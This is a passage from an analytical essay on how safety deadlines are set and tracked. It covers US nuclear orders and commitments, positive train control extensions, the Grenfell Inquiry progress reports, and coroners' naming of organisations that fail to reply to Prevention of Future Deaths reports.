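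Suppose one reactor refuels every 18 months, with outages in October 2013 and April 2015. It must finish the work by the second outage, 20 months before the end date of December 2016. Another refuels every 24 months and shut down in January 2013, just before its plan was due. Its next two outages fall in January 2015 and January 2017, a month after the end date. Its operator must use the January 2015 outage for all the work that needs a shutdown, or pay for an extra outage. Without the end date, the operator could have waited until January 2017, and postponing refuelling would have postponed the safety work too.

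Operators had to report their progress to the NRC every six months. A typical report listed each milestone with its target date, current status and any revised date. Showing both dates on the same line made it harder for operators to move a deadline unnoticed.

Most reactors had the portable equipment and the gauges in place by the end of 2016. Some boiling-water reactors received extra time because their cooling strategies relied on the new vents, which were on a later schedule. In June 2013 the NRC had replaced its vent order with a stricter one, EA-13-109, requiring vents that would still work after fuel had begun to melt. The latest date for the first phase became 30 June 2018, 18 months after the original end date, and the second phase had until 30 June 2019. Because the later dates came with a stricter requirement, they were not simply slippage.

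The orders allowed the NRC to relax any condition if an operator showed good cause. The NRC did so for Oyster Creek in New Jersey and Pilgrim in Massachusetts, two old plants whose owners had decided to close them. It moved their vent deadlines past the planned closures, and both plants shut before the new deadlines. Few engineers would install expensive equipment for a year or two of use, but people living nearby faced the extra risk until the plants closed.

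The hazard analyses ran later than the equipment work. The NRC had sent letters requiring each site to reassess its earthquake and flood hazards. It moved the first earthquake deadline for plants in the central and eastern states from September 2013 to March 2014, and the last detailed earthquake studies arrived around the end of 2019. Few people are qualified to do these studies, and the studies depend on one another, so threatening enforcement could not have sped them up much.

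The legal force of the orders probably explains only part of their success. The nuclear industry had proposed its own programme of portable equipment before the NRC issued its orders, and some companies had already begun buying pumps. The NRC was therefore ordering companies to do something they had helped to design and largely knew how to do.

### When a nuclear operator only makes a promise

Nuclear operators also give the NRC dates they set themselves. A regulatory commitment is an operator's formal written promise to the NRC to take a specific action, whether the operator volunteered it or agreed to it. In 1999 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote guidance on managing these commitments (NEI 99-04), which the NRC accepted in 2000. The guidance separates commitments from obligations, which are the legally binding requirements in rules, licences and orders.

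The difference matters most when an operator wants to finish late. An operator under an order needs the NRC's written agreement, while one with a commitment can assess the change itself using questions in the guidance, such as whether the change is significant for safety and whether the commitment was meant to restore compliance with a binding rule. Depending on the answers, it may have to consult the NRC first, report the change later or only keep a record. If the operator simply breaks the commitment, the NRC can send a notice of deviation and ask for an explanation, but it cannot fine the operator for that alone.

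This flexibility is useful because a plant can accumulate hundreds of promises over several decades, some about equipment it no longer uses, and a regulator that had to approve every change would have less time for the dangerous ones. But the arrangement works only if the regulator knows what operators have promised. A 2011 audit by the NRC's Inspector General found that staff did not share a clear understanding of what counted as a commitment and were inconsistent in their three-yearly audits of how plants managed commitments. The agency also had no systematic way to track commitments, which a regulator needs in order to tell which ones are overdue.

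The earlier history of the vents allows a rough comparison between a promise and an order. In 1989 the NRC encouraged owners of the oldest type of boiling-water reactor to install hardened vents voluntarily, and nearly all of them did. But the designs varied from plant to plant, including in how well operators could have used the vents without electricity. There was no common standard until the orders of 2012 and 2013 set one.

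Voluntary action worked less well for severe accident guidelines, which tell plant staff what to do once fuel has started to melt. The industry adopted them in the 1990s, but in 2011 NRC inspectors found that plants varied in how well they kept the guidelines up to date and practised them. A promise to install something once is easier to keep than a promise to maintain it for 20 years. Even so, in 2015 the Commission decided against requiring the guidelines by rule, and operators gave new written commitments to maintain them.

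### Positive train control and the moving deadline

Positive train control (PTC) is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorised entry into work zones, and trains running through switches set the wrong way. The NTSB had called for such automatic protection since a collision in Connecticut in 1969. In September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, while its driver was sending text messages, and 25 people died. Five weeks later the Rail Safety Improvement Act became law. It required PTC by 31 December 2015 on main lines with regular passenger services and on the largest freight railways' main lines that carried certain toxic materials.

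The railways had seven years, but none could buy a complete system that worked on everyone's tracks. American freight and passenger trains constantly run on lines that other companies own, so a locomotive from one railway had to communicate with equipment from another. The railways also had to obtain radio spectrum and put up thousands of antennas. In 2013 the Federal Communications Commission stopped much of the antenna work for about a year while it settled how to protect historic and tribal sites. A handful of suppliers served the whole industry. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which enforced the law, had warned Congress in 2012 that most railways would miss the date.

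By the autumn of 2015, the railways were threatening to stop carrying passengers and toxic chemicals on the affected lines from 1 January, because they could not legally run without positive train control (PTC) after that date. The chemicals included chlorine for treating drinking water. Congress could not accept the disruption that enforcing the deadline would cause, so in October it moved the deadline to the end of 2018.

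The new law allowed a further extension of up to two years if, by the end of 2018, a railway had installed all the hardware, acquired the necessary spectrum and trained the employees who needed training by then. The big freight railways and Amtrak, the national passenger operator, also had to have PTC running on more than half of the required territory or route miles, while the smaller railways had to have begun testing it in service. Railways had to set yearly targets and report against them. The FRA published their progress every quarter and could fine a railway for missing the targets in its own plan.

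The published figures made slow progress hard to hide. At the end of 2016, PTC was running on about a sixth of the required freight route miles and a quarter of the passenger ones. A year later NJ Transit, one of the country's largest commuter railways, had equipped fewer than one in ten of its locomotives and cab cars. It then cut services to free trains for the work, closing its Atlantic City line for several months. It installed the required hardware by the end of 2018, but only four railways had PTC fully in place by then. On 29 December 2020, five years after the first deadline and two days before the last possible one, the FRA announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 required route miles.

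The extensions rewarded delay to some extent. A railway that had spent heavily to meet the 2015 date gained no obvious advantage over one that had waited. NJ Transit's rapid progress in 2018 also suggests that at least one railway could have gone faster earlier if its managers had been willing to accept the disruption. The extra years also led to deaths. In December 2017 an Amtrak train entered a 30 mph curve at about 80 mph near DuPont, Washington, and three people died. PTC was not yet working on the line, which had opened to passengers that morning.

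However, the railways probably could not have met the original date by trying harder. Nearly all of them missed it, including those that had started early, and the government caused the antenna freeze. The date still had some effect, since Amtrak switched on PTC over most of its own track between Washington and Boston in December 2015. Neither side seems solely to blame, but the 2015 extension looks mainly like a correction of an unrealistic date. Congress's larger mistake was to set one distant deadline in 2008 with almost nothing enforceable before it. If the first law had included the conditions added in 2015, Congress would have learned years sooner which railways were unable to make progress and which were just slow.

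### Choosing a date

| Work | Who set the date | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British signal-sighting standard | Inquiry | December 2001 | On time, then improved |
| British TPWS | Government, by regulation | End of 2003 | On time, with exemptions |
| Automatic protection on fast British routes | Inquiry | 2008 | Regulator still wanted a plan in 2021 |
| US portable pumps and generators | NRC, by order | End of 2016 | Mostly on time |
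| US reactor vents | NRC, by order | End of 2016 | Stricter order, with dates in 2018 and 2019 |
| US positive train control | Congress, by statute | End of 2015 | Finished at the end of 2020 |

Dates were met most often where engineers already knew how to do the work. Legal force helped, but PTC missed its binding date, and the signal-sighting standard was finished on time without one. Six cases can't prove much, and the people setting the dates may have given legal force to the easier jobs. Still, the cases suggest that dates should be based on what the work involves.

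The more severe a hazard is, the more disruption regulators should accept to deal with it. If a fault could kill a planeload of people next week, the regulator should ground the fleet until the fault is fixed, however long the repair takes. Most hazards are less urgent, and for those the deadline should depend on how long people can reasonably live with the risk while someone removes it.

A regulator that accepts a distant date for a permanent repair should set a very near one for interim protection. In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed on a sharp curve in Philadelphia at more than twice the speed limit, killing eight people. Positive train control (PTC) was not yet working there. Before trains ran again, Amtrak took a matter of days to change its existing signalling so that it would slow any train approaching the curve too fast. The DuPont curve had no such protection two and a half years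 later.

Installing PTC can also create a hazard. In February 2018 the freight railway CSX had turned off its signals at Cayce, South Carolina, while it upgraded them for PTC. A CSX crew left a switch in the wrong position, and an Amtrak train ran into a parked freight train, killing two of Amtrak's crew. Pressure to finish sooner can increase this risk if it means more work on live track at once.

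An organisation can estimate parts, staff and maintenance windows with fairly simple arithmetic. In the invented cargo-door case, the airline allowed itself 12 months after the design's approval, all of Year 2, to fit its 40 aircraft. If each aircraft has a major hangar check every 18 months, about 27 would come in during that time, and the airline would have to take the other 13 out of service specially. Anyone who had asked about hangar space on day 80 could have foreseen this. The airline could have paid for 13 extra visits or offered to fit each aircraft at its first major check after the design was approved, with a final date of 30 June in Year 3.

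The airline would also have needed an interim measure, such as having a second person check the door latches by hand before every departure. If that were in place, taking six more months to do the job in an orderly way might be reasonable, but otherwise the 13 extra visits seem worth making.

When a recommendation needs new legislation, a single completion date is misleading because it makes the addressee answerable for Parliament's timetable. It is better to set one deadline for the government to publish a draft bill and a second that runs from when the law passes. The government fully controls whether it meets the first deadline, so it has no good excuse for missing it.

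Milestones matter more when the end date is further away, but missing them needs to have its own consequences. The 2008 law gave American railways 18 months to submit their plans for positive train control (PTC), but a railway could submit a plan and still be far from having a working system. The 2015 conditions were harder to meet through paperwork alone, because an inspector could count the radios on the locomotives. Railways also had to meet these conditions to get two more years to finish, an extension they badly wanted.

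## What must a public progress report show?

An inspector can count the radios on a locomotive, but most people outside a safety programme know only what the organisation running it publishes. The British government's reports on the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, for example, are unusually detailed, but a reader can't tell from any single report how late the work is.

On 14 June 2017 fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A public inquiry published its Phase 1 report, on the night of the fire, in October 2019 and its Phase 2 report, on the causes, in September 2024. The Phase 2 report made 58 recommendations. The government and the other recipients accepted 49 in full and nine in principle, according to the law firm Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026 on its response*.

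### The reports and their counts

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) publishes an annual report each February and progress reports in May, September and December. It translates them into the 11 languages most widely used in the Grenfell community, according to MHCLG's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026). Each entry in a progress report quotes the recommendation and gives its status, what the addressee promised and a completion test, which begins "This recommendation will be complete when". Most entries for open items also list what officials have done and name the official responsible. The dates are on a separate timeline.

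| Report | Complete | Newly complete | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1 | – | 2% |
| September 2025 | 3 | 2 | 5% |
| December 2025 | 8 | 5 | 13% |
| February 2026 | 12 | 4 | 20% |
| May 2026 | 21 | 9 | 34% |
| September 2026 | 30 | 9 | 49% |

The totals for late 2025 come from *Grenfell Inquiry Phase 2*, a solicitor's summary (Tresham, 2026). The May 2025 figure was calculated by subtracting the two items that the second report added, according to *Grenfell Inquiry updates include new construction oversight and resident evacuation plans* (International Fire and Safety Journal).

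The ministry now counts 61 recommendations instead of 58 because it includes three unfinished ones from Phase 1, on evacuation plans. That is reasonable, but it makes the fractions easy to mix up. In February 2026 the building safety minister wrote to the House of Commons housing committee about progress. Beyond the Vote's summary of her letter, *Letter from the Parliamentary Under Secretary of State for Building Safety* (2026), gives 12 completed items out of 58. Two of the 12 came from Phase 1, so the correct figure was either 12 of 61 (20%) or 10 of 58 (17%). The difference is small here, but it would be large in a programme that added 30 easy items to its list.

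The minister, Samantha Dixon, wrote in *our work on Grenfell recommendations is real but not complete* that the government was on track to complete 70% of the recommendations by the end of 2026. The ministry's annual report used "closed" for this forecast in one place and "implemented" in another, which are different claims.

To meet its forecast of completing 70 per cent of the 61 items, or 43, by the end of the year, the government needed 13 more completions after 10 September. It had managed nine in each of the two previous periods. Of the 31 items still open, six were waiting for proposals on fire safety guidance that officials expected by March 2027. At least five more needed Acts of Parliament, which the timeline puts in 2027 or later. That leaves at most 20 items that could be completed in time, so the forecast looks optimistic, though not impossible. The next report was due in December,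 according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Government Progress Report* (2026). It had apparently not appeared by 4 December, so nobody outside government could yet check the forecast.

### What counts as complete

By September 2026 the government had completed nine of the 28 recommendations on the construction industry. To do so, it had:

- reviewed the definition of a higher-risk building, and left it unchanged
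- moved fire safety work into one department
- widened the membership of an advisory committee
- published a statement of what fire engineers should know
- received a panel's report on building control, which completed two recommendations
- set up a website to track inquiry recommendations
- obtained advice on the keys that firefighters use to control lifts
- raised awareness of gas shut-off valves.

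None of the nine closed recommendations needed an Act of Parliament. The 19 still open include creating a single regulator for the whole construction industry and regulating fire engineers by law, and each of these counts as one recommendation, the same as each of the nine.

Several of the nine recommendations asked for little and were genuinely completed. For example, the inquiry asked only for a panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should check that buildings meet the regulations, so the panel's report completed that recommendation. The count doesn't cover whether the checks will change.

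The gas valves are a weaker case. The inquiry wanted a law requiring gas companies to check at least every three years that they could reach the valves, and to report the results to the Health and Safety Executive. The government accepted this in principle, but made the fair point that some valves might need more frequent checks and others less frequent ones. It then set a completion test of communicating "a broader awareness" of what the valves are for. Readers who see the word "complete" are unlikely to guess that the government could meet this test without creating a legal duty.

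The Scottish Government seems to have made this kind of mistake. The inquiry also recommended a legal requirement for ministers to keep a public record of recommendations by inquiries, coroners and parliamentary committees. The UK government built a website covering inquiries since 2024, said it would consider a legal requirement, and closed the item. The June update of the Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) then described the item as completed "following the introduction of the legal requirement".

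A more worrying problem is that the government accepted some recommendations in full but set completion tests that require less than the inquiry recommended. The inquiry wanted a licensing scheme for the main contractors on higher-risk buildings, mainly residential towers. Under the government's test, the item is complete once officials have finished a review and "have a plan to introduce licensing". The timeline still lists legislation for 2027 to 2029, so officials may well keep the item open until contractors need a licence, but the test would let them close it years earlier. The test for fire risk assessors is much better because it requires legislation and a common standard of competence.

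Even a weak published test of whether a recommendation is complete is better than none. After Phase 1 of the Grenfell Inquiry, the Mayor of London said the government had not completed any of the 12 recommendations aimed mainly at it. A government spokesperson called this "unfounded" and pointed to the new building safety regulator, according to Inside Housing's *LFB completes majority of Grenfell Inquiry recommendations*. Without an agreed definition of completion, the two sides could keep disagreeing indefinitely.

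For items that need an Act, the timeline gives "2027 to 2029 (when Parliamentary time allows)". That condition makes the date hard to miss, and ministers partly control whether it is met, since the government decides how the House of Commons spends most of its time. The final date also differs between documents. In 2025 the government said the work would take at least four years from its response that February, which set a minimum but no deadline. In a letter a year later, the minister promised to finish everything within four years of the response, by February 2029. The progress reports of 2026 give the end of 2029.

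### Why the cladding figures measure something else

The progress reports also give figures for existing buildings with unsafe cladding. At the end of July 2026 the ministry was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres tall, according to the UK government. Work was complete on 1,833 of them, or 39%.

This figure and the 49% of recommendations completed measure different kinds of progress since the fire. The recommendations are meant to change how people design, approve and manage buildings and how public bodies respond to emergencies, while the cladding programme removes a known hazard from occupied buildings. The government reports the programme under "wider reform", separately from the 61 recommendations. Ministers could complete all 61 without any cladding being replaced, and replacing all the dangerous cladding would not by itself change the system that allowed it.

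The building count is closer to a measure of danger, though it has problems too. Between March and July, the number of buildings where work had started rose from 2,399 to 2,551, but their share fell from 56% to 54% because the ministry had added 375 buildings to the total it monitors (the March figures are in the UK government's *Progress report May 2026* (2026)). Finding more unsafe buildings is good for the people inside them, even if it lowers the percentage.

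The ministry also estimates that it is monitoring only 64% to 81% of the buildings it expects its programmes to cover, which implies a total of roughly 5,800 to 7,300. The 1,833 finished buildings are therefore between 25% and 32% of the expected total, well below 39%.

### Dates that move between editions

Approved Document B is the official guidance on meeting England's fire safety rules for buildings. Seven of the inquiry's recommendations depend on revising it. The government first promised that the Building Safety Regulator would consult in autumn 2025 on changes. Later publications gave the following dates:

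| Published | Date for the consultation | Date for the regulator's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 2025 | 2026 |
| February 2026 | April to June 2026 | October to December 2026 |
| May 2026 | Complete | 2027 |
| September 2026 | Complete | By March 2027 |

The consultation opened on 25 March 2026, a week earlier than the date in the February report but about three months late even if the deadline is taken as the end of 2025. In January the UK government's *Implementation timeline for Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* still listed the consultation under 2025, without marking it complete. By May the government had removed the 2025 date from the timeline and listed the consultation as a completed milestone for 2026. The September report still contains the original promise, but a reader would have to know to look there.

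The explanation for the second delay is also incomplete. In September the government attributed the March 2027 date to the volume and technical nature of the more than 500 responses. But on 20 May, six weeks before the consultation closed, the timeline had already moved the proposals to 2027. There may have been a good reason in May, such as the late start, but the timeline doesn't give one.

A reader can work all this out only by comparing old editions, so those editions must remain available. The government originally published the September 2025 report on a page where it planned to publish the next one. The UK government (2025) has since given the report its own page, and the National Archives holds the original. A dated list of changes, like the update log Anthropic keeps for its safety roadmap, would make most of this comparison unnecessary.

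The Scottish reports are easier to use. For each recommendation that affects Scotland, officials print one target date beside the account of recent activity. They also say whether the UK Parliament controls the matter and whether the change needs legislation or only guidance. In March 2026 the Scottish Government gave 31 December 2026 as the target for the lift keys, the gas valves and the public record of recommendations, and 31 December 2029 for a library of information on construction products.

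These dates are probably less precise than they look, since a target of 31 December usually means that officials have settled on a year. The format also loses information. By June the Scottish Government considered the first three items complete and had replaced the date in each entry with "Complete", so a new reader could no longer see that officials had closed them about seven months early. For the gas valves, officials still planned to ask the Health and Safety Executive to confirm the position across the UK.

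### The arithmetic of being late

Two figures can summarise how late a programme is. The on-time rate is the share of actions due so far that were finished by their due dates. The median slippage is the middle delay when the delays are sorted by length.

Suppose a housing association promises seven actions after a fire and reports its progress on 31 December of Year 2. All dates in the table are month ends.

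| Action (invented case) | Original date | Latest date | Finished | Months late, original date | Months late, latest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the fire manual | March, Year 1 | March, Year 1 | March, Year 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Train caretakers | June, Year 1 | June, Year 1 | June, Year 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Send advice to residents | September, Year 1 | December, Year 1 | December, Year 1 | 3 | 0 |
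| Replace alarms | December, Year 1 | June, Year 2 | June, Year 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Inspect every flat | March, Year 2 | December, Year 2 | December, Year 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Replace fire doors | December, Year 1 | September, Year 2 | October, Year 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Install sprinklers | June, Year 2 | June, Year 3 | Not finished | 12 (forecast) | Not yet due |

By the original dates, all seven actions have fallen due, and the association finished two on time (29%), with a median delay of six months. By the latest dates, only six have fallen due, because the association has moved the sprinkler deadline to next June. It finished five of those six on time (83%), with a median delay of zero. The second set of figures is better only because the deadlines moved. If the managers had also moved the fire door deadline back by one more month, they could have reported that every action due was finished on time.

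Some of the new dates may have been sensible, but a progress report should explain them and keep the old ones. The US register of drug studies measures delay against the original schedule, which removes much of the temptation to delete old dates.

Leaving out unfinished work also makes delays look shorter. Without the sprinklers, the median slippage falls from six months to four and a half. Even with them included, the median would still be six months if they slipped to Year 6. A report should therefore also name its most delayed item, particularly when that item probably matters more to residents than the manual does.

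### Seven fields for each item

Most of the problems above come from missing information. A useful report would give seven things for every recommendation.

| Field | What it lets a reader do | In the Grenfell reports |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | Measure slippage | Sometimes, in the text of the promise |
| Current date | Know when to check | Yes, on a separate timeline, often only a year |
| Reason for any change | Tell a better plan from drift | Occasionally |
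| Owner | Know whom to ask | Usually, while the item is open |
| Completion test | Judge whether "complete" is justified | Yes, of uneven quality |
| Evidence | Check the claim | Mostly while the item is open |
| Verifier | Know who else has checked | Rarely |

Naming an owner is a strength of the Grenfell reports. In September 2026, one director at the ministry was responsible for 15 of the 19 open construction items, which is useful to know if several fall behind schedule at once. But a director can't introduce a bill, so the report should also name a minister for items that need legislation.

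The September report tends to drop the evidence once an item is closed, which is when it matters most. Often it says only that the recommendation "is complete and has been fully discharged". One such item is the move of fire safety work into a single department. In February the ministry said it had transferred the last budgets in January and closed the item, subject to some parliamentary debates. In September the completion test beside the word "Complete" still listed the budget transfer as "expected in autumn 2026". Little safety depends on this accounting step, and the September entry may simply be out of date, but a reader can't tell whether the budgets have moved.

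A progress report should also give evidence of results, not just of completed actions. By October 2025 the London Fire Brigade had met its target for 90% of staff to complete online training on water supplies at fires, but by December only 79% had passed the accompanying knowledge check to the required standard. The ministry published both figures in its annual report. The second is more useful because it measures whether staff had learned the material.

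Progress reports most often leave out who verified the work. An independent peer review examined the fire brigade's process for learning from past incidents before the government closed that item. By contrast, the recommendation on architects' training will be complete when the Royal Institute of British Architects finishes reviewing its own changes and confirms that they are sufficient. Outside inspectors sometimes pass work that has left the hazard in place, but an outside check is still better than having people assess their own work.

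Filling in seven fields for 61 items is a lot of paperwork, and officials could reasonably object that the time would be better spent on the reforms. But they already write most of this material. Keeping the original date takes seconds, and they need to give a reason only when a date changes.

### Who reads the reports

Bereaved families and survivors may want to know whether the government has done what it promised. Construction companies mostly need to know when a new duty will apply to them, and law firms summarise the reports for that purpose. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025), the Cabinet Office's online dashboard, lets anyone search by recommendation, by owner or by whether the addressee accepted in full. The Cabinet Office's description mentions no way to search for overdue items. The government promised to refresh its inquiry dashboards quarterly, but this dashboard's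 log shows updates about every 16 weeks, some of them only to the user guide.

These readers can complain about a missed date, but a parliamentary committee can question the minister in public. The minister writes to the Commons housing committee when a report comes out, so its MPs know what progress the government says it has made. But Parliament lacks a settled way of following inquiry recommendations over many years, as ministers, committee members and sometimes the governing party change.

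In December 2025 the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee began an inquiry into how Parliament could do this. The immediate cause was the inquiry into how NHS patients were given infected blood, which made recommendations to Parliament itself. The committee has heard from that inquiry's chair, Sir Brian Langstaff, and from INQUEST, a charity that supports bereaved families. It has also received written evidence from Keith Conradi, a former head of the AAIB, and jointly from Charles Vincent and Carl Macrae, the critic of healthcare recommendations. The committee should finish its inquiry in early 2027.

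A House of Lords committee has proposed a new parliamentary committee to scrutinise how governments respond to inquiries. A dedicated committee could remember old promises and notice repeated excuses. But the existing committees know their subjects better, and a housing specialist, for example, is more likely to notice that a completion test is too weak. Perhaps one committee should track the dates and pass overdue items to the specialists. MPs will have little time for this work, so they need a short list of missed original dates more than another long report. One model is the US Transportation Secretary's annual list for Congress, which must explain each missed deadline on airline recommendations.

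The housing ministry expects about 70% of the recommendations to be done by the end of 2026, and it plans to review then how often it reports. The rest will include most of the recommendations that need legislation, which are the most likely to be delayed. The committee will not finish until early 2027, so the ministry could start reporting less often before Parliament has decided how to use the reports.

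## Does naming late responders make them answer?

Everyone who received a recommendation from the Grenfell Tower Inquiry answered it. Coroners in England and Wales, who investigate violent, unnatural and unexplained deaths, sometimes get no reply when they warn an organisation of a danger. Since the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner, Judge Alexia Durran, has published the names of those who fail to reply. Some of those named then replied, and the latest list is very short. Naming may not be the reason, because other things changed at about the same time, and a reply may contain no promise to act.

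### The duty to report and the duty to reply

A coroner who learns of circumstances that could cause further deaths, and believes somebody should act, must send a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report to whoever may have the power to act. The danger need not have contributed to the death under investigation, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs* (2022).

In a PFD report, the coroner may describe the danger but may not say what the recipient should do about it, so the report isn't quite a safety recommendation. Durran (2025), in *Report of the Chief Coroner to the Lord Chancellor*, complains that the press often refers to coroners' "recommendations", which gives the public unrealistic expectations.

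The recipient has 56 days to reply in writing, unless the coroner grants an extension. The reply must set out what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes to do nothing. On paper, this rule is stricter than the American and European transport rules because it covers anyone the coroner writes to and requires dates for any proposed action.

However, the law sets no penalty for ignoring the deadline. The coroner's role ends once the report goes out, so the coroner can't rule on whether a reply is adequate or check that a promised change has happened. Durran's guidance tells coroners that even chasing a missing reply would "exceed their powers", according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). A coroner may still tell the bereaved family that no reply came, or forward an inadequate reply to a regulator, though that second option seems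 to require the coroner to judge the reply.

### Publishing the names

Durran announced the new policy in September 2024 and published the first list on 31 December. Before publishing it, her office contacted every coroner area to confirm that each reply was missing and that the coroner hadn't granted an extension. She had planned to publish a list once a year, according to Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025), but now publishes one every six months.

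Each entry lists the person who died, the coroner, the organisations that received the report and the reply's due date. The Chief Coroner's office removes the entry once the reply arrives. The office has some discretion over whom to name, since the policy in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)* is that it "may" publish the names.

Law firms disagreed about the length of the first list. Bolt Burdon Kemp's *Why we need criminal sanctions for organisations ignoring coroner’s warnings* counted 50 organisations in January 2025. Ashfords counted 37 in February, including 17 in healthcare, and Clyde & Co's *Coroners seek new approach to encourage compliance* (2025) counted 46 in March. One likely reason is that the Ministry of Justice and a few others appeared several times, and a firm could count each of them once or every time it appeared. Late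 replies can't explain the differences, because the count fell and then rose.

Counting reports is safer. The table shows how many were still listed in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) in late August 2026.

| Replies due | List published | Reports still listed | Reports per month covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 13 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 | 25 | 2.2 |
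| 14 December 2024 to 13 June 2025 | 30 June 2025 | 12 | 2.0 |
| 14 June to 12 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 13 December 2025 to 14 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 3 | 0.5 |

The first row conflicts with the Chief Coroner's annual report. Durran wrote in 2025 that 16 reports issued in 2024 still lacked at least one reply, yet almost a year later the website listed 25 from the 2024 list. That number should only fall over time, so either the two figures are based on different rules or nobody has kept the older part of the page up to date.

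### Why the Tracker finds many more missing replies

The Preventable Deaths Tracker, a research project founded by the epidemiologist Georgia Richards, collects PFD reports and the published replies. According to TLT's *Prevention without power*, it classed 25.2% of replies as overdue on 1 July 2025. But Clyde & Co concluded that only about 2% of reports had gone unanswered, after dividing Durran's 16 reports by the 713 that coroners issued in 2024.

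Earlier research found even larger gaps in replies than the Tracker did. *A systematic narrative review of coroners’ prevention of future deaths reports (PFDs)* (Bremner, Heneghan and colleagues, 2023) brought together 17 studies, several of which counted missing replies. Patient Safety Learning gives a later count from the Tracker.

| Reports covered | Unit counted | Share missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
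| All, July 2013 to June 2022 | Reports with no available reply | 36% | Bremner and colleagues |
| On medicines, July 2013 to February 2022 | Individual replies expected | 51% | Bremner and colleagues |
| All in the Tracker, later count | Reports with no reply | 28%, plus 14% with only some replies | Patient Safety Learning |
| All in the Tracker, July 2025 | Individual replies | 25.2% | TLT |
| Issued in 2024 | Reports still missing a reply after the naming | 2% | Clyde & Co |

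Most of the difference between 25.2% and 2% probably comes from the years covered. The Tracker's figure includes replies that were due a decade ago and are now unlikely to arrive, while the first official list covers less than one year. The Tracker also depends on what the judiciary has published. A reply can be missing from the website because a coroner's office never forwarded it or because the Chief Coroner decided not to publish it. The official list is meant to leave out such cases, because coroners' offices first confirm that each reply is missing.

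The 2% figure also understates lateness. It omits everyone who replied late but before Durran wrote her annual report, including those who replied because she had named them. And replies to reports from the last weeks of 2024 weren't yet due when the first list closed. If coroners issued reports at an even rate, replies to about 570 of the 713 were due by then, and the 25 reports still on the website would be about 4% of those.

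The Tracker's total is a poor guide to recent behaviour because it includes an old backlog. Of roughly 5,300 reports, 1,495 (28%) are unanswered. If coroners issued 700 more reports and every recipient replied on time, the share would fall only to about 25%.

The fall from 36% to 28% is also weak evidence for the naming policy. Coroners had issued 4,001 reports by June 2022 and issued another 1,282 in 2023 and 2024. The total had probably reached 5,300 by the end of 2024, so most of the fall seems to have come before anyone was named.

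### Did the naming work?

Naming seems to have brought in some replies. Durran reports that overdue replies arrived after she published the first list, and Bolt Burdon Kemp describes an "initial influx" by March 2025. The later official lists are also shorter, which is slightly better evidence than it looks. The oldest list has the most entries per month, but if nothing had changed it should now have the fewest, because the organisations on it have had the longest time to reply and get their names removed.

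The Ministry of Justice accounts for much of the improvement. Ten of the 25 reports still on the first list went to the ministry or its prison service, but none of the 24 on the later lists did. The ministry may have been embarrassed into replying, especially as it is also responsible for policy on coroners. But with the ministry's help, Durran also sent coroners updated contact details for government departments. Some reports may have been going to the wrong address, in which case the new details would explain part of the improvement.

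Two other organisations, the College of Policing and the Royal College of Psychiatrists, are on all of the first three lists, so being named once evidently did not make either of them answer reliably.

The lists also contain mistakes. Clyde & Co knew of at least one organisation that had replied but was still on the first list, and had heard of others. The organisations are listed under "Sent To", so the column may sometimes include recipients who replied as well as those who didn't. Two entries on the first list give due dates only 32 and 43 days after the report, which can't be right if the recipient had 56 days to reply.

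The number of reports also changed, from 569 in 2023 to 713 in 2024 and 654 in 2025, according to *Coroners statistics 2025* (2026). Recipients had more reports to answer in 2024 and coroners' offices had more replies to track, which may explain some of that year's missing replies. But the 8% fall in 2025 is far too small to explain the much shorter lists since then. Coroners could also have shortened the lists by granting more extensions, but the lists don't show how many they granted.

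Durran introduced the policy everywhere in England and Wales at once, so there are no similar organisations outside it to use as a comparison group. She also announced it almost four months before the first list, so anyone with a reply due that autumn had already been warned. Comparing replies before and after January 2025 would therefore miss part of any effect.

A much better test would compare the date each reply was due with the date it arrived. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* did this for an earlier period, using 118 reports that coroners had sent to NHS bodies. Of the replies, 38% came on time, 13% came late and 49% were missing. The same calculation for 2023 and 2025 would show whether more recipients now meet the deadline.

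The official lists can't supply those figures, because an entry disappears when the reply arrives. The Chief Coroner could keep the entry and add the date of the reply. Readers could then tell a reply that came two days late from one that took two years, though organisations that answered late would probably object to staying on a public list.

I suspect naming made a real difference to large public bodies with a press office and a regulator to worry about. It probably matters less to a small care home little known outside its area. Larger organisations were already more likely to reply than smaller ones before the policy began, according to one of the studies that Bremner and colleagues reviewed.

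### What the replies contain

Suppose a coroner warns a hospital that nurses can't hear the alarms on its bedside monitors. The hospital could get its name off the list of late responders by replying that engineers will fit louder alarms at all 60 beds by 30 September, but also by replying only that it takes safety seriously and has reminded staff of its existing policy.

Researchers have found that many replies to PFD reports have little substance. Baker and colleagues examined 210 replies to reports on deaths linked to mental health between 2010 and 2020. According to *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, which summarises their findings, some replies were generic and didn't address the coroner's concerns, some cited existing policies that would not have prevented the death, and some blamed another organisation.

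The Independent Advisory Panel on Deaths in Custody sampled replies and found that very few gave specific timelines for carrying out the work, according to TLT. Some of the others may not have needed a timetable, because they described finished work or refused to act. But a recipient that promises action without giving dates has not met its legal duty to provide a timetable, even though the official list counts it as having replied.

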